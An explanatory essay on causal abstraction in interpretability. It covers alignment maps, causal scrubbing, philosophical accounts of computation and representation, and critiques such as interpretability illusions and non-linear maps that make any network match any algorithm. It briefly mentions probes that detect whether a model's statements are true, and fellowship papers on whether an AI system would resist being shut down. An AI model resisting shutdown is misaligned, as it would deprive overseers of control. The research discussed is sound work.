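The theorems allow researchers to treat a direction in a network's activations as a variable, but don't help them choose which directions to treat this way. Geiger and colleagues regard that choice as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

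### From the network to the algorithm in four steps

The algorithm for the small network stores each input in its own variable and outputs "true" if both are true. Four steps turn the network into this algorithm.

The first is a bijective translation, which redescribes the model in new variables without losing any information. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with a and b gives

a = x₁
b = x₂
h₃ = x₁
t = 1.28a + 0.60b
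f = 1.8

The variables a and b determine h₁ and h₂, so they describe the same network in different coordinates. Geiger and colleagues proved that every bijective translation is an exact transformation, with ordinary interventions on the new variables matching interventionals on the old ones. They define modular features as variables that such a translation can produce and that form an intervention algebra.

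The definition doesn't limit translations to rotations, though many interpretability researchers believe rotations are enough to find a network's features, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and others found "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks that no rotation can separate. But the proof works for every reversible translation, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

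The other three steps lose information:

1. Marginalisation drops variables. Here it drops h₃. Nothing depends on h₃, but if t had used it, the new rule for t would use x₁ directly.
2. Variable merge combines several variables into one. The outputs t and f become a single variable, o, whose value is a pair of numbers. For the input (0, 1) it is (0.60, 1.8).
3. Value merge treats different values as the same. The pairs (0, 1.8), (0.60, 1.8) and (1.28, 1.8) all become "false", and (1.88, 1.8) becomes "true". For a and b, 1 becomes "true" and 0 becomes "false".

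This leaves the algorithm, which passes every test. For instance, setting a to 0 when both inputs are 1 lowers t to 0.60, so the network and the algorithm both output "false".

In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues proved that any alignment map for such an abstraction can be built from one marginalisation, one variable merge and one value merge, in that order. In their short proof, the marginalisation drops the leftover variables, the variable merge combines each group, and the value merge translates the values. The translation from h₁ and h₂ to a and b has to come before these steps, because the algorithm's two variables both depend on the same two neurons.

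The paper's definition of constructive abstraction is slightly looser than Beckers and Halpern's, which required every low-level state to have a translation. In the small network, setting a to 0.9 corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, so the alignment map leaves that value out. Interchange interventions never produce it, because they only use activations that some input produces. These activations also determine the translation, because the activation that the input (1, 0) produces at the chosen place must stand for the value that the algorithm's variable takes on (1, 0). If two inputs produce the same activations there but different values of the variable, the abstraction fails.

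A value merge can go wrong by discarding a difference that the output depends on. This happens in the paper's own illustration, a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. After marginalisation, its rules are

y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂)

The last step of the illustration reduces y₁ and y₂ to a single fact, whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. This works for ordinary inputs, but it can fail when values from one run are inserted into another. With (5, 1) as the base and (2, 1) as the source, replacing the base values of y₁ and y₂ with the source values gives ½(1 + 0 + 5 + 1) = 3.5. The high-level model predicts 5, because x₁ is the larger number in both runs. The network also uses the size of the difference between x₁ and x₂, so the merge is not a valid abstraction once interventions on the middle layer are allowed.

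Philosophers have discussed the same choice of values for decades. In an example Stephen Yablo published in 1992, a bird learns to peck at anything red, and someone shows it a crimson target. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. A value merge that combines all the shades of red describes the cause better.

The same operations work on models with infinitely many variables. Geiger and colleagues wrote bubble sort as a causal model that can handle a list of any length. The algorithm repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Marginalising the individual comparisons leaves the state of the list after each pass. Merging the whole history of each position into one variable produces a model with feedback loops. A value merge then keeps only the final number in each position, which gives a model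 that maps an unsorted list directly to a sorted one.

### Does the theory cover causal scrubbing?

The methods that Geiger and colleagues set out to unify include sparse autoencoders, probes, steering a model by adding to its activations, and ablation (damaging part of a network to see what it stops doing). Causal scrubbing is a good test of whether the methods can be unified, because another group, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built it for its own purposes. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and six colleagues described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. According to Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing*, the main idea is that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations researchers can replace without changing the network's behaviour. Redwood's researchers used the method to study how a small language model continues patterns from earlier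 in a text, and how another model classifies sequences of parentheses.

Take the network that adds three numbers, and suppose the hypothesis is that one group of neurons, L, carries x + y, that another group, M, carries z, and that nothing else matters. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input, causal scrubbing works like this:

1. Replace the activations at L with those from a random input whose x + y is also 3, such as (0, 3, 7).
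2. Replace the activations at M with those from a random input whose z is also 3, such as (8, 4, 3).
3. Replace all other activations with those from any random inputs.
4. See whether the output is still 6.
5. Repeat with many inputs, and measure how much of the network's performance survives.

If L really held y + z and M held x, the output would be 10 + 8 = 18, and the hypothesis would fail. In a deeper network, the algorithm repeats this for whatever L and M depend on, all the way back to the input. Each path through the network can end up with values from a different input, and the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

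An interchange intervention changes a value in the algorithm and tests whether the network's output changes to match, whereas causal scrubbing leaves every value in the hypothesis unchanged and tests whether the output stays the same.

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues could not use the hypothesis as the high-level model. They used a model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether scrubbing has taken place. The causal scrubbing score then measures how closely this model approximates the network. The mathematics is correct, but the hypothesis the researcher wanted to test is no longer part of the abstraction and only determines which activations to replace. Geiger and colleagues treat ordinary ablation similarly, and acknowledge that it can show whether a network uses a concept but not how.

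In 2023, three researchers compared causal scrubbing, which one of them had helped develop, with interchange interventions and locally consistent abstraction. They found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

Causal scrubbing accepts any hypothesis in which every part of the network carries the whole input. If the hypothesis is that part L carries x, y and z separately, the only input that matches the base on all three is the base itself, so scrubbing changes nothing at L and the output stays correct. An interchange intervention can show that such a hypothesis is wrong. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, but a network that carries only x + y at L gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

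In another example, causal scrubbing did better than the early form of interchange intervention, which changed one variable at a time. A network has five copies of a circuit that checks whether a number is between 5 and 10, and it answers by majority vote. The false hypothesis is that two copies only check for "at least 5", two only check for "at most 10", one checks both, and the answer is "yes" if at least four checks succeed. Swapping a single copy's output never refutes this, because the other four copies outvote it and the hypothesis also predicts that the answer stays the same.

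Now suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18. When the input is 7, scrubbing can replace the first two copies' values with their values for 18, which is also at least 5, and the next two copies' values with their values for 1, which is also at most 10. Four copies then vote "no", and the network gets 7 wrong. Across the three inputs, the network should answer "yes" a third of the time, but under scrubbing it does so only 11 times in 48. Later versions of interchange interventions can also refute the hypothesis, because they allow several copies to be swapped at once.

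Both methods test only the final output, so they can accept a hypothesis with invented variables that don't affect that output. An IIA of 100 percent therefore doesn't guarantee an exact abstraction when the algorithm has several intermediate variables. The full definition of causal abstraction also compares the intermediate values, so it would reject such a hypothesis.

Locally consistent abstraction also compares intermediate values, but it checks only one step of the calculation at a time. If a network averages the results of two copies of the same circuit, this method will often accept a hypothesis that mentions only one copy, while the other methods reject it. It also tolerates small errors better. Suppose one program simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and another uses 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost identical, so the local error is small. But the motion is chaotic,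 so the final positions are completely different after enough steps, and a method that compares outputs would reject the second program as a description of the first.

A common framework makes it easier to see why the methods disagree, but it doesn't settle which kind of mistake matters more. Researchers also still treat them as separate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes interchange interventions as part of causal abstraction and discusses causal scrubbing separately, alongside activation patching and causal mediation analysis.

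### Ibeling and Icard's work on causal reasoning

Duligur Ibeling, the second author of *Causal Abstraction*, had been writing with Icard about the logic of causal claims since 2018. Their first paper, *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018), analysed sentences of the form "if A were the case, B would be" by intervening on a computer program and running it, and gave axioms for such sentences. Ibeling extended the approach to programs that make random choices in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (2018). Ibeling and Icard's 2019 proof about programs and causal models built on this work. ML Anthology's *Ibeling, Duligur* lists three later papers by the pair, on the causal hierarchy (2020), a topological view of causal inference (2021) and rival causal frameworks (2023).

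The causal hierarchy, which Pearl made well known, has three levels. The first is about what people observe, such as how many patients who took a pill recovered. The second is about interventions, such as how many would recover if everyone took it. The third is about counterfactuals, such as how many would recover with the pill but not without it. Knowing everything at one level usually leaves questions open at the next. For example, if the recovery rate would be 50% whether everyone or no one took the pill, the pill may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and harm the other half.

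*Probabilistic causal logics* (Ibeling, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same subjects, shows that this gap exists in almost every causal model, not only in examples like the pill. The 2021 paper used topology to define "almost every" precisely. Researchers therefore nearly always need further assumptions to draw causal conclusions from observations.

The thesis also measures how hard it is to reason at each level. The problem is to decide whether any causal model makes a given statement true. Each statement uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine inequalities, which may add and multiply probabilities. Ibeling proved that this problem is complete for a class called ETR, whether the probabilities concern only observations, or interventions too, or counterfactuals as well. ETR contains the problems that one can efficiently restate as asking whether some real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial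 equations and inequalities, and a complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. By this measure, reasoning about counterfactuals is no harder than reasoning about ordinary probabilities. Without multiplication, the problem for ordinary probabilities is NP-complete, which most computer scientists think is easier.

In the thesis, Ibeling also found that every model in Donald Rubin's potential-outcomes framework is an abstraction of some structural model. Many statisticians prefer Rubin's framework, which starts from a list of what would happen to each person under each treatment instead of from equations.

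Total cholesterol shows why this might be true. Suppose a patient has a total of 200 and a healthy heart, but a diet that also sets the total to 200 would make the patient ill. A list of outcomes can contain both facts, but a structural model whose only variables are total cholesterol and heart health cannot, because under Halpern's axiom, forcing a variable to the value it would have anyway changes nothing else. A structural model that separates the two kinds of cholesterol can represent both facts, since the diet changes the mixture while leaving the total at 200.

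### What the paper needed a logician for

The theorems in *Causal Abstraction* include none of the results about probability, because Geiger and colleagues left probability out to concentrate on neural networks that always give the same output for the same input. The connection with logic is in the intervention algebras. Many mathematicians could have written the proof of Theorem 20, which uses standard techniques from algebra and logic. But Geiger and colleagues also point out that intervention algebras already exist in the semantics of predicate logic, which a person would probably need training in logic to notice. To work out whether "for every x, x is mortal" is true, a logician lets x stand for one thing after another while keeping every other variable fixed. These changes obey the same two laws as hard interventions, and every intervention algebra has the same structure as some set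 of them.

Much of the paper required other knowledge. Its definitions of exact transformation and constructive abstraction adapt those of Rubenstein and colleagues and of Beckers and Halpern. The survey of methods, a large part of the text, required close knowledge of the interpretability literature. Researchers also built the practical tools without waiting for the theory. The Stanford group was swapping activations by 2020 and introduced distributed alignment search two years before the journal published the definition of an interventional. The logic explained why swapping directions is a legitimate intervention only after researchers had found that it worked.

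Other researchers have since developed the formal theory further. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) uses category theory, a general mathematics of structures and the maps between them, and covers probabilistic models and counterfactual questions. Icard still sees a role for logic. On a fellowship page at IAS, an institute for advanced study in Amsterdam, Icard describes a plan to combine logic research with recent developments in AI, and singles out a project on learning causal abstractions of deep learning models.

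Icard and Clark Barrett jointly supervised Ibeling's doctorate in computer science at Stanford. The thesis was about the logic of causality, so Ibeling counts as formally trained. Stanford University's *Postdocs* lists Ibeling as a postdoctoral fellow in the philosophy department, at the Suppes Center and Logical Dynamics, and Stanford University's *Thomas Icard* names Icard as the sponsor. There is no public record of a later post. Ibeling has continued to publish in logic, including a paper with Icard and Milan Mossé that PhilPeople lists in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* for 2025. Only one of the six publications that ML Anthology lists is about interpretability, so Ibeling does not count as absorbed.

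## Philosophers on what it means for a network to carry out a computation

The general theory specifies when an algorithm matches a network's causes and effects. Philosophers had long asked the broader question of what it takes for a physical system to run a particular computation. In 1967, Hilary Putnam gave an early answer, which was that some mapping must take the system's physical states to the computation's states, so that each step of the computation has a physical counterpart. He later attacked this answer because such a mapping almost always exists.

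### A rock that runs every program

Putnam's 1988 argument is about machines with a finite list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. To illustrate it, we can compare a traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red with a rock lying in the sun.

1. Watch the rock for six seconds. It is slowly warming, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states at successive seconds p₁ to p₆.
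2. Define "red" as "p₁ or p₄", "green" as "p₂ or p₅" and "amber" as "p₃ or p₆".
3. Under these definitions the rock goes red, green, amber, red, green, amber, just as the traffic light does.
4. The laws of physics took the rock from each state to the next, so each step also caused the one after it.
5. Nothing here depends on the rock or the traffic light. Other definitions would make the same rock run any other machine of this kind.

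Putnam concluded that every ordinary object implements every abstract machine without inputs and outputs. For machines with inputs and outputs, he argued that anything that behaves outwardly as a program specifies would implement every program that produces the same behaviour. If so, a claim about which program is running inside would add nothing to a description of the behaviour. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that the molecules in a wall must be moving in some pattern that matches a word-processing program.

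David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, whereas a computation also determines what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the traffic light has a fourth state, flashing, which it enters only after a fault and which is always followed by red. The rock was never in a state labelled "flashing", and nothing about the rock makes it true that red would have come next. If a cloud had covered the sun, the rock would also have passed through states that the definitions don't mention.

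Chalmers also found that this requirement is too weak for machines without inputs. A rock would meet it if it contained a clock that ticks whatever happens and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. The machine's states that never occurred can correspond to other dial settings, and the clock ensures that each combination of clock reading and dial setting leads reliably to the next. Chalmers therefore described computations as combinatorial state automata, whose state is a list of separate components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the pattern the computation specifies. There is no reason to expect the parts of a rock to interact like the parts of a calculator.

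### Implementation as causal abstraction

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard keep Chalmers's idea and use causal abstraction to make the "pattern" precise. Their principle, "no computation without abstraction", is that a system implements a computation only if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. A translation describes the same system in new variables.

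The hard question is how much freedom the translation should have. Geiger and colleagues explore it with the four-input matching algorithm, which compares the inputs in each pair and then compares the two results. Psychologists use a version of this matching task with pairs of pictures, such as two shapes and two faces. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees can solve it if they first get help from symbols, but pigeons have not solved it.

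Now consider a second circuit with two intermediate variables:

D₁ = 1 if the first pair matches, otherwise 0
D₂ = 1 if both pairs match or neither does, otherwise 0
output = D₂

D₂ already contains the final answer, and nothing uses D₁. The algorithm is still an abstraction of this circuit under a translation, because D₁ and D₂ together contain both of the algorithm's intermediate results. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₁ equals D₂ exactly when the last pair matches.

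To set "the first pair matches" to true, a researcher sets D₁ to 1 and also changes the rule for D₂, so that D₂ checks only the last pair. With the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the circuit normally outputs 0, because the first pair differs and the last pair matches. After both changes it outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Setting D₁ alone would leave the output at 0. The circuit matches the algorithm only if the researcher is allowed to rewrite one of the circuit's rules, and many people would deny that this circuit works by comparing the two pairs separately.

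### When a network represents something

Asking what the circuit represents might exclude such cases. If a child solves the picture task by comparing the pairs, something in the child's mind presumably stands for "those two faces have the same expression". To decide when an internal state stands for something, Geiger and colleagues use three criteria that one of them, Jacqueline Harding, set out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). Harding turned conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept into experiments on language models.

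One of her examples is BERT judging whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation could be true only if BERT represents parts of speech in the first place. According to Harding's criteria, a set of activations represents a property if:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
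- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding tests the first criterion with a probe. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information they share is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) measures the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. For example, if half the words are nouns and half are verbs, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average error of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information.

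The second criterion needs an intervention that removes the information and leaves everything else in the activations alone. If the network then does worse at the task, it was using the information. But nobody knows how the later layers read the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. The intervention, a, has to satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in, meaning that the intervention must leave all of these probes less certain. If a probe goes from 90 percent sure that a word is a noun to 50 percent, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. Harding suggests that plausible probes should be linear, and that no smaller probe of the same type should do as well, but she regards the full list of conditions as an open problem.

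It is also hard to intervene on one kind of information without affecting others. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT prefers "waves" to "wave", perhaps because it represents both which nouns are plural and how the sentence is structured. If the intervention damages both kinds of information, we can't tell from a change in BERT's answer which one mattered.

The third criterion allows a representation to explain failures. An activation misrepresents "waltzes" if it causes the rest of BERT to process the word as a verb. If correcting that activation made BERT accept the sentence, the result would support the researcher's explanation.

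On their own, probes address only the first criterion. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probes to an apparatus that reads the ripples on a pond. If someone throws block letters into the water, the apparatus might recover the word the letters spelled, even though the pond doesn't represent it. The two philosophers recommend interventions instead, and present causal abstraction as a general framework for them.

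One of their cases is a network trained on written records of Othello games, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers used probes to read the board state from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, its moves changed to suit the new position. Chalmers, who has since turned to interpretability, uses the same case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most probes detect a concept such as "cat", but the Othello probes detect a proposition, such as "there is a black tile on e4". Chalmers wants methods that recover the propositions a system represents, and points out that standard probing needs a separately trained probe for each one.

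Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a particular task, which may suit an experiment but makes explanations less general. Yetman also drops the misrepresentation criterion, which ties correct representation to success and incorrect representation to failure. Someone who reads a map of Toronto with the compass upside down will reliably get lost but is still using a map. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour, whether successful or not, and play a causal role in producing it.

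Geiger and colleagues find that the odd circuit also meets all three criteria, provided one identifies its representations with operations on the circuit instead of with particular variables. Loose rules for translation will therefore make the rules for representation loose too.

### Which mappings should count

In 2025, Sutter and others gave the triviality argument a mathematical form. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a network that gives the same answers as an algorithm also implements that algorithm under some translation. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts and counterfactuals does not rule out these implementations, because the translated variables meet it.

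Geiger and colleagues don't think the result is disastrous, because the proof shows how to change a network so that it behaves as if one step of the algorithm had come out differently. On Woodward's view, a causal explanation should provide that kind of control. They are even inclined to treat their condition as sufficient for implementation as well as necessary. But they accept that the required changes may be too complicated for anyone to find or carry out, and that such an explanation may be little help in predicting new behaviour.

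They think prediction requires a stricter standard. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child solved the task by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for shapes and arrows. If the child fails, the internal state that seemed to mean "same" meant at most "same expression". Likewise, a translation that researchers fitted to one set of inputs may not hold for another. The algorithm will predict behaviour on new inputs only if the network itself turns those inputs into the right intermediate values.

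There is some evidence that real networks do this. In one study, researchers located variables with linear mappings and used them to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as the price question from the Alpaca experiments with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The network that learned clock arithmetic also suggests a link between algorithms and generalisation. Millière and Buckner describe how it first memorised its training examples, then built up the Fourier method while still failing on new sums. Its scores on new sums jumped only after training had removed the memorised answers.

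This gives a reason to prefer simple mappings such as rotations, since later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction. If only linear mappings were allowed, the odd circuit would no longer qualify, because "D₁ equals D₂" isn't a linear function of the two variables. But whether a mapping is linear depends partly on which variables one looks for. In the first Othello study, only non-linear probes could read the board well. In a second study, linear probes worked when the variable was whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. If non-linear mappings had been banned, the board would have seemed absent to anyone looking for black and white pieces.

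According to the 2025 paper, a claim that a system implements an algorithm has to specify the algorithm, a mapping, and a set of operations that behave like separate interventions. The paper leaves open which mappings to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to depend on how a given kind of system works and learns, so the right limit on mappings for artificial networks may be wrong for brains.

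### The case for philosophers, and the doubts

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that the field should work with philosophers continually instead of occasionally borrowing their ideas. Seven of the nine authors are in the University of Copenhagen's philosophy department, one jointly with computer science. Some of their examples clarify terms. For instance, interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction in its activations, and for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first a vehicle and the second its content, and experiments on one don't automatically answer questions about the other.

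Their most persuasive example is about detecting lies. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's beliefs. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes often relied on features that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Any careful machine-learning researcher might have made that criticism, but Levinstein and Herrmann also drew on the philosophy of belief to argue that an internal state is a belief only if the system acts on it. Testing this required a different experiment. Partly in response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new datasets and intervened on the activations, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

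In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over the representations it has learned. On their account, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's intermediate values at each layer, not just its outputs. They think the whole field depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms such networks learn.

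Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way of dividing up a network, because biologists usefully describe the same organism in terms of molecules, cells or organs, depending on what they want to know. They cite causal abstraction as support, since it allows several correct descriptions at different levels. The dispute affects whether one judges a mapping by how well it fits a structure that is already there or by how useful it is for some purpose.

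Williams and colleagues also answer several doubts about their proposal. One is that armchair theorising is useless. They reply that much of the philosophy they cite draws closely on recent experiments, and that some philosophers try to replicate studies or turn concepts into tests. Another is that philosophers don't know enough about neural networks. They concede that this is true of some, but point to a growing number with training in computer science or neuroscience. A third is that researchers already draw on philosophy, and they reply that this borrowing is often selective.

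The hardest doubt to dismiss is that interpretability researchers could do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues answer that doing it well takes philosophical training and knowledge of the literature. Their examples show philosophers making useful contributions, but can't show that nobody else would have made them.

### Harding's route, and a fellowship for philosophers

According to her CV, Harding earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Cambridge in 2016, a master's there in 2017, and a master's in logic and computation at Amsterdam in 2019. She then began a joint doctorate in philosophy and Symbolic Systems at Stanford, where she has taught mathematical logic and metalogic. She was an author of the 2018 verb-agreement study led by Mario Giulianelli, so she was working on interventions as a logic student, two years before the Stanford group's first swaps.

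Harding counts as formally trained because she has degrees in philosophy and logic. Her CV, last updated in December 2023, gives 2026 as the expected date of her doctorate. The MINT Lab's undated profile, *Jacqueline Harding*, describes her as a doctoral student at Stanford and a research affiliate of the lab, which studies AI and ethics at the Australian National University. There is no public record of a job after the doctorate, so she does not count as absorbed.

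Harding was a research fellow at the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, from January to August 2023. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophy doctoral students and postdocs a grant of $60,000, plus their student fees and help with housing. The work was full-time, so fellows had to set aside any research that didn't fit the programme. They heard talks from philosophers such as Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves and from AI researchers such as Jacob Steinhardt and Rohin Shah. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) lists a grant of $1,433,000 that covered the fellowship, a technical workshop and competition prizes.

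The fellows wrote eighteen papers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. They also received $50,000 for a workshop to connect conceptual and technical researchers, and arranged a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Most of the work on the page's news list is about other parts of AI safety, such as whether an AI system would resist being shut down. Harding's paper on representation is the only item on the list about the insides of neural networks. She presented that research in New York in March 2023, only two months into the fellowship, so she had probably started it before the fellowship began.

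The fellowship paid philosophers to spend several months learning about AI safety, but it did not train them specifically for interpretability, and it seems to have run only once. Zhang wrote in the comments under the announcement that a second year would depend partly on how the first went, and the fellowship's page covers only 2023. In *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026), Daily Nous could not determine whether the center still employed any philosophers. Robert Long, a philosopher who used to work there, now directs Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the possible wellbeing of AI systems.

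## Objections that the tests are too easy to pass

Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which mappings should count, and in practice researchers judge a mapping mainly by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Since 2023, critics have found several ways to get a high IIA from a network that doesn't use the proposed variable, so a high score alone doesn't show that a network uses it.

### Swaps that wake a dormant direction

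Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a learned direction can change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. They explained this with a network that has three internal numbers:

h₁ = x
h₂ = 0
h₃ = x
y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals the input, which reaches the output through h₃. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected because changing it does not affect the output. They call h₂ dormant because it is zero for every input but would affect the output if changed.

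Take 3 as the base and 7 as the source. The internal numbers are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7), and swapping h₃ makes the output 7, as one would expect. Now swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ instead:

- The source minus the base is (4, 0, 4).
- Its component along the halfway direction is (2, 2, 0).
- Adding this to the base gives (5, 2, 3).
- The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7.

This swap works for every pair of inputs, although it doesn't alter h₃. It picks up the difference between the two runs from h₁ and affects the output through h₂. Swapping either number alone would not change the output.

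Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model, when it completed sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and others had already found that parts of layers 7 and 8 send a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that parts of later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 contributes almost nothing, yet distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction there that seemed to carry the signal.

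For comparison, the researchers also ran DAS on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's tendency to choose the right name over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 percent removes that tendency, and above 100 percent the model tends to choose the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Preference moved (%) | Answers changed (%) |
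|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the block of neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole block of neurons | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

The block has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions have no effect on later computation. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction eliminated most of its effect, whereas it would have done little harm if the direction had carried the signal. Swapping the whole block had a slight effect opposite to the intended one. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The researchers could even find a direction in the block with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random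 numbers.

The misleading direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, so a researcher who looked only at IIA would have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts of the model share this signal, and that shifting the preference almost halfway is a large effect for one part. In a second experiment, on factual recall, the swaps did change answers, making a larger model, GPT-2 XL, put a landmark in the wrong city. The effect again disappeared when the disconnected part of the direction was removed.

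In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

The three-number network itself lends support to the first point. Rotating the axes describes the same network with three different numbers:

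a = 0.71x
b = 1.22x
c = 0
y = 1.41a + 1.73c

Here a is the amount along the halfway direction, and it now looks like the normal route from input to output, while b is disconnected and c is dormant. The old h₃ equals 0.82b + 0.58c. It therefore mixes a disconnected number with a dormant one, so by the same definition h₃ is now the illusion.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry in their example, but answer that a redescription of GPT-2 that made the misleading direction look normal would have to mix activations from different components, such as the block of neurons and the residual stream. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the network's own division into components deserves special weight. The general theory of causal abstraction allows any reversible translation, so it gives the division no special weight. Someone who wants to know which component is responsible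 for a behavior has a good reason to respect the division, and can use the checks in the table.

### If any reversible map is allowed

DAS looks only for directions, but the theory doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that a network then matches every algorithm for its task perfectly, under five assumptions:

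1. One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some activations would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
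5. The network does the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second assumption before training if one ignores rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, because some models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

The proof relies on the fact that a swap produces a combination of values that no ordinary input produces, so the map can treat that combination in any way one likes. The network that adds three numbers shows how this works:

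1. Give every input a code, such as 135 for (1, 3, 5) and 456 for (4, 5, 6).
2. Choose a map that turns the activations for an input into its code, repeated in every position. In a layer with two positions, the base becomes (135, 135) and the source becomes (456, 456). One can reverse this because no two inputs share the same activations.
3. Let the first position stand for x + y. Anyone who knows the code can work out x + y.
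4. Swap the first position, which gives (456, 135).
5. Calculate what the algorithm predicts. The source's x + y is 9 and the base's z is 5, so the answer should be 14.
6. Find some activations that make the network output 14, and define the reverse map so that it turns (456, 135) into them.
7. Do this for every combination, with different activations each time, and then for every layer.

The network now passes every test. But someone who thinks it stores y + z could use the same codes with a different reverse map. The source's y + z is 11 and the base's x is 1, so this map should turn (456, 135) into activations that make the network output 12. Two incompatible algorithms then each have an IIA of 100 percent on the same network. In each case the map is a huge lookup table that does the adding itself. Unlike Putnam's definitions for the rock, these maps also give the right answer under every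 swap.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists. To test whether it could be learned, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. They began with the task from the first DAS paper, deciding whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With rotations, IIA for the comparisons between objects fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer uses those variables by that point. With the non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of a variable depended on the kind of map.

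Sutter and colleagues then tried an untrained network with random weights. In the best of five attempts, their most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 percent in the first layer, where guessing would give about 50. But for the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, IIA with non-linear maps stayed at about 50 percent even in trained networks. They think their map was too small for this. Even with a proof that a map exists, researchers can be far from a method of finding it.

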